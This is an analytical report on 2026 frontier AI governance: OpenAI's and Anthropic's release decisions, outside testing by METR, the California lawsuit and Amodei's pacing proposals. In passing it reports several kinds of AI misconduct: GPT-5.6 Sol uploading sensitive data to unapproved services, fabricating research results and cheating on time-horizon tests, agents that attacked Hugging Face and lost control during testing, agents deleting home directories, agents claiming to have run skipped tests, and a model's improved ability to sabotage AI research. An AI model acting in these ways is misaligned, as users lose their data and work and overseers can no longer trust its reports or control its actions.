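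OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous hacking skills because it couldn't rule them out, but that it lacked long-range autonomy because there was no evidence of it. The second assumption was convenient because OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which it acknowledged wouldn't be adequate if the framework required safeguards for internal use. This doesn't prove bad faith, since OpenAI may have read the framework that way all along, but a clarification published before the release would have been much more convincing.

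The dispute looks more important after the events of the summer, because the safeguards were for models used inside OpenAI and the Hugging Face attack began there, though with other models. Johnston and Calvin told Fortune (2026) in July that the attack seemed to put the company's internal model at the framework's Critical level.

### Whether any authority acted

No authority is known to have acted on the February allegation. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation.

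California did act over Hugging Face, opening a formal investigation in August and serving a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. The Midas Project had made a similar allegation about an earlier model.

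Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to Newsday's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major lab had identified. Several other labs have had similar incidents, but that is a better argument against suing only OpenAI than against the claim that the company misled the public.

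### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview first to selected organizations in Project Glasswing, its program for defending software against attacks, rather than releasing it to everyone and watching for misuse. A model that finds flaws in widely used software can help attackers as much as defenders, so the early access is meant to give defenders time to fix those flaws first.

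Each approach has weaknesses. OpenAI's depends on a monitor that missed some risky requests in tests. Anthropic's depends on choosing trustworthy organizations and on none of them losing control of their access. It also leaves out some small software projects, even though attackers may target them.

On June 2, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026). Within two weeks, Anthropic had also launched Mythos 5 and then suspended access. The newsletter calls this a federal suspension, so it isn't evidence of Anthropic's own caution.

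Ordinary developers got the closely related Claude Fable 5, whose safety classifier can switch a session to a weaker Claude model. Anthropic's wider release was therefore fairly similar to OpenAI's in February.

It is hard to say when a rival offered abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos. Transformer reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a shorter time horizon than Mythos by METR's standard method, but cheating made the Sol figure unreliable, and time horizons don't measure hacking specifically. Sol was also one of the two models whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Users were getting access to Sol that month, with safeguards that OpenAI had switched off in its tests. If the break-in shows that Sol was comparable to Mythos, defenders had a head start of about three months.

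### Caution, computing power and publicity

Anthropic could have had other reasons to limit access. A company short of computing power has to ration its most expensive models and may prefer to call this caution. Judging by the revenue figures in its share filing, Anthropic's sales rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Serving that many new customers probably left little computing power for a large model.

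Restricted access can also be good publicity, since customers may want a model more if its maker considers it too dangerous to sell freely. And because competitors can't train their own models on a restricted model's answers, it is harder to copy.

A shortage of computing power would explain high prices or usage limits, but not why Anthropic built the program around defensive security. It also doesn't explain Fable's safety classifier well, although a weaker model is cheaper to run. Caution seems to best explain who got access, while limited capacity may help explain why so few got it at first.

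Even if caution was the main motive, the decision is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution cost it a lot of revenue. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it was holding back its strongest model. A delay that clearly sent customers to OpenAI would be a much harder test of its caution.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-5.6 Sol

The main concern with GPT-5.6 Sol was how it behaved for ordinary users. When OpenAI replayed its employees' coding tasks with Sol, in about one task in 400 the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples, according to Transformer, include uploading sensitive data to unapproved services and making up research results.

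That rate was far higher than GPT-5.5's, and a company whose agents did 10,000 such tasks a day would have about 25 of these incidents. OpenAI said they happened because the model was overly focused on finishing tasks and tended to treat anything the user hadn't forbidden as allowed.

It advised users to supervise the agent, especially on long tasks. Transformer objects that people buy a capable agent so they don't have to supervise it, and that inexperienced users may not notice a mistake until the damage is done. The deletion of home directories in July supports this objection.

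OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result that made its new model look worse than the old one. But it knew before the wider release that the model had become less reliable in this respect, and released it with a warning. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI considered fixing the problem first, or how long that would have taken.

### The terms of outside testing

METR had unusually good technical access to Sol. OpenAI gave it the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw written reasoning and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. OpenAI also answered METR's questions about its key safety claims. The railfree version matters because testing only the final version shows how well the safeguards work, but not what the model could do without them.

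The legal terms were more restrictive. METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to approve its post. The two sides informally understood that OpenAI would use this right only to check for confidential information, and METR was free to publish anything that depended solely on public information. METR considers such reviews reasonable and calls the evaluation "an excellent step forward", but warns the public not to rely on it as robust formal oversight.

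That description is fair. OpenAI doesn't seem to have abused its power of approval, but an informal understanding protects a tester only as long as the company honors it. A tester that wants access to the next model also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whatever the contract says.

Access to confidential information can make a reviewer more critical. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

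METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR had reasoned similarly about Sol. It concentrated on measuring capabilities because it considered them a more important limit on catastrophic risk than alignment, at least for current models. Such conclusions go out of date quickly because, at METR's latest doubling time, time horizons grow about 2.6-fold in five months. Its judgement of Anthropic's July models is therefore much weaker evidence about December's models.

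Apollo Research had given a similar warning in February. It found GPT-5.3-Codex much better than earlier models at sabotaging AI research when told to. The model averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It rarely deceived anyone unprompted. Apollo noted that this improvement may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model can't do.

### What would show that competition shortened testing

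The same-day launch in February doesn't by itself show that anyone cut testing short. OpenAI could have hurried to match Anthropic, or it could have held a finished model until the day of Anthropic's announcement, in which case the rivalry gave testers extra time.

The timing could even have been chance. If two companies each make eight notable releases a year, on randomly chosen days out of 250 working days, the chance that they share at least one release day is about 23%. Chance is a less likely explanation when companies watch each other this closely, but even if the timing was deliberate, we would learn only that OpenAI or Anthropic chose its launch day with the other in mind.

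Testing times would be more useful, but few are available. OpenAI reports 3,526 hours of attacks on its monitor, which could mean 22 people working full time for four weeks or 88 people for one week. The UK institute took 10 hours to succeed, but it may have had the model for longer. METR doesn't say how long it had access to Sol.

If companies published the date each outside tester received a nearly final model and the release date, anyone could check whether testing gets shorter when a rival is about to launch. Three releases are far too few for this, and the comparison would also have to account for other causes of shorter testing. A minor update may need less testing than a new model, and automated tests can do in a day what used to take a week.

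Internal records could settle an individual case. The strongest evidence would be a test plan, a later decision to shorten it, and a dated message giving a competitor's launch as the reason. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it would help to know whether OpenAI decided in advance what kind of jailbreak would delay the release, or only after its testers had found six jailbreaks.

The California lawsuit might reveal such records. The California Department of Justice says OpenAI has so far answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The department also says OpenAI has told it of more than 80 times the company lost control of its agents during testing.

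The complaint alleges that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". If proven, this would show that OpenAI hurried, but not necessarily because of competitors. A company with no close rival might also hurry to earn revenue sooner or to use a better coding agent in its own research.

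## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI development

Between July and November 2026, employees and executives of the leading AI companies asked three times for help slowing down their industry, each time more specifically. By early December, Congress had passed none of the measures they requested.

### The July letter and the September essay

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, 1,134 AI company employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Their employers included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. By August 2, the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026).

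The letter asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI endorsed the idea but expected the need to arise "at some point in the future", which a company could agree to without delaying any releases.

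Amodei went further on September 12, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models now. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

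He proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). At the White House on September 29, the labs signed a voluntary accord that left them to police themselves.

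### The November plan, measure by measure

On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes much of the proposal's wording.

Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they started training it or using it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. A rule that applied only at release would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But each company would assess its own models, and OpenAI had underestimated that one. The duty to disclose may achieve more, because it would cover serious incidents during testing that the public might otherwise never hear about.

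Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also have to test frontier models. A law could give testers stronger rights than METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI could veto METR's report. But a law couldn't make the tests more accurate, and cheating could still spoil results such as the estimate of Sol's time horizon.

The embedded evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. They would assess whether a company's safety practices are adequate and work as described. At OpenAI, an evaluator might have told the company's leaders about the agents' message board before the July attack. That would have helped only if someone had then stopped the tests, which the staff on call in June did not do.

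For such cases, Amodei wants the government to be able to block internal training and use as well as releases, through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. At present, each company decides whether its own safety framework allows it to continue. Amodei also proposes capability thresholds, beyond which a company couldn't train or deploy a model unless its safety and security had improved to match. Lifland supports the power to block, but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is weak. He would rather cap the computing power companies use for AI research, which an inspector could probably measure more easily than safety.

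The last measure is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. During that time, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. If Anthropic finished a much stronger Claude on March 1, its engineers would have to write code for training the next model by hand or with an older Claude until May. Evaluators could use those months to find out whether the new model cheats or hides its mistakes before its code is used to train its successor. The wait is between half and four fifths of METR's latest doubling time for time horizons.

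The rule would be hard to draft. A company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as "significant". The same coding agent could also be used to repair both a customer product and a training program, and only the second use would break the rule.

### What it would leave untouched

None of these measures would make an agent obey an instruction like "don't change the database" or stop it from claiming to have run tests it skipped. These failures mostly waste a developer's time, and no regulator would treat them as serious incidents. Maintainers would still have to send back working code that ignores a project's conventions.

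The plan would also do little to prevent file deletions. It doesn't cover tokens, backups or the setup of an issue assistant, which were the weak points at PocketOS and Cline. Outside tests could measure how often a model destroys users' work, but they might not prevent a release, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite finding a similar problem itself. A power to block unacceptable risks to the public would be unlikely to cover damage to one person's home directory.

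Amodei's remarks on liability matter more to ordinary users. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. A business like PocketOS could still sue, though a court would have to divide the blame among several companies.

### Why companies ask for common rules

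Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between this and Amodei's 60 to 90 days as a sign of pressure from investors and the race with other labs. Anthropic had sold shares to the public earlier that month.

Anthropic has made other sacrifices. It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and is moving over 100 more technical staff to safety and security work. But Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Parekh, so Anthropic could drop them if a rival pulled ahead.

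A lab that slows down alone may lose its place, as in the race model. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports Anthropic's statement that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

An agreement among the labs would deal with that problem but could break competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly could look like one. Amodei wrote in September that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that within about a week, four consumers had cited both statements in a lawsuit. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI illegally agreed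 to slow AI, which could harm paying subscribers.

Public support for the same idea doesn't prove that companies made an agreement, since each could have reached its view independently. But the lawsuit shows that a company takes a legal risk just by welcoming a rival's proposal.

AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the companies from competition (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Lawyers disagree about whether an exemption is necessary. One position in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate hosted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, is that existing law can recognize genuine, narrow cooperation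 on safety.

Legislation would largely avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. That is a good reason to go to Congress, whatever else the companies hope to gain from it.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. He argues that large labs can absorb the rules' fixed costs, but that the rules don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In September, Karpf (2026) had agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objected that Amodei was proposing to set the pace while running the company that was winning.

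Sacks's argument about small custom models is the weaker half of his case, since the plan covers only companies at or near the frontier. A waiting period could hurt the leader most, because Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a company that was catching up wouldn't have to wait. His argument is stronger for a new lab that has just reached the frontier, which would have to pay for assessments and audits out of much less revenue than Anthropic's. Exempting everyone else would also leave out small models that people can download and strip of safeguards, which safety advocates worry about.

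### China and open-weight models

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and none of the executives who backed the September call runs a Chinese company. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If each wait delayed American developers by the full 60 to 90 days, between two and six waits would use up that lead. The actual delay would be shorter because research would continue with older models.

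Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and supports three bills to do so. Anthropic has argued that Chinese companies could otherwise catch up with or overtake American ones. Restrictions may protect the American lead, but they also mean asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to hold back its industry. The American and Chinese governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

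Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also complicate a slowdown because nobody can make users wait before building on a published model. In July, many in the industry signed a letter defending such models as part of a long tradition of improving on existing technology. Anthropic didn't sign, but said it had never advocated a ban, according to Willison. Restrictions could also hurt defenders, such as the Hugging Face staff who relied on an open model to analyze the July attack.

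### Verification

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means or how to implement it. The November plan partly addresses this problem, at least for American labs, because an embedded evaluator could check the logs to see which model had written a piece of training code. No outsider has such access in China, and Amodei acknowledges that verifying an authoritarian government's compliance would be a challenge.

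A fixed wait is still easier to verify than some alternatives. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The pause then depends on the test result, and models like Sol cheat on tests. An evaluator can count days without trusting a benchmark score, though someone would still have to decide which models are strong enough for the rule to apply.

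### Too slow or not slow enough

Amodei himself makes the best-known case against delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A delay of a few months could matter a great deal to someone who is ill now. The waiting period limits this harm because it restricts research on stronger AI, not sales or medical research. Delaying releases is more of a problem, and for coding tools it could even postpone safety improvements, such as those in GPT-6 Astra.

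Others think the plan would barely slow anything. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that Anthropic's 14-day version would postpone it by about two weeks. Delaying pretraining by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These are medians from a very uncertain model, and the first estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Two months is still far less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Only a much longer wait, or thresholds that actually stopped some training, could make up the difference.

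Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14 days to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving near a cliff in thick fog, and he wants the car to stop. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, Lifland would resume research as slowly as the race allowed. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

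Lifland and Amodei disagree mostly about how long it will take to make very powerful AI safe. Lifland expects it to take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he considers an agreement with China close to essential. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and mentions international coordination only briefly. Neither can show that he is right, but the plan depends heavily on Amodei's optimism. Some of his staff don't share it. VandeHei and Allen relay a report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI think the companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

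### Replies and legislation up to December

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. That is truer of Washington than of other labs. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's second essay, called for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

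In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that agreement on federal AI rules was almost unimaginable that year, and by December 2 there were still no new laws. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, which would let California keep and strengthen SB 53.

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined the calls for an AI bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. If he vetoed a bill, its supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override the veto.
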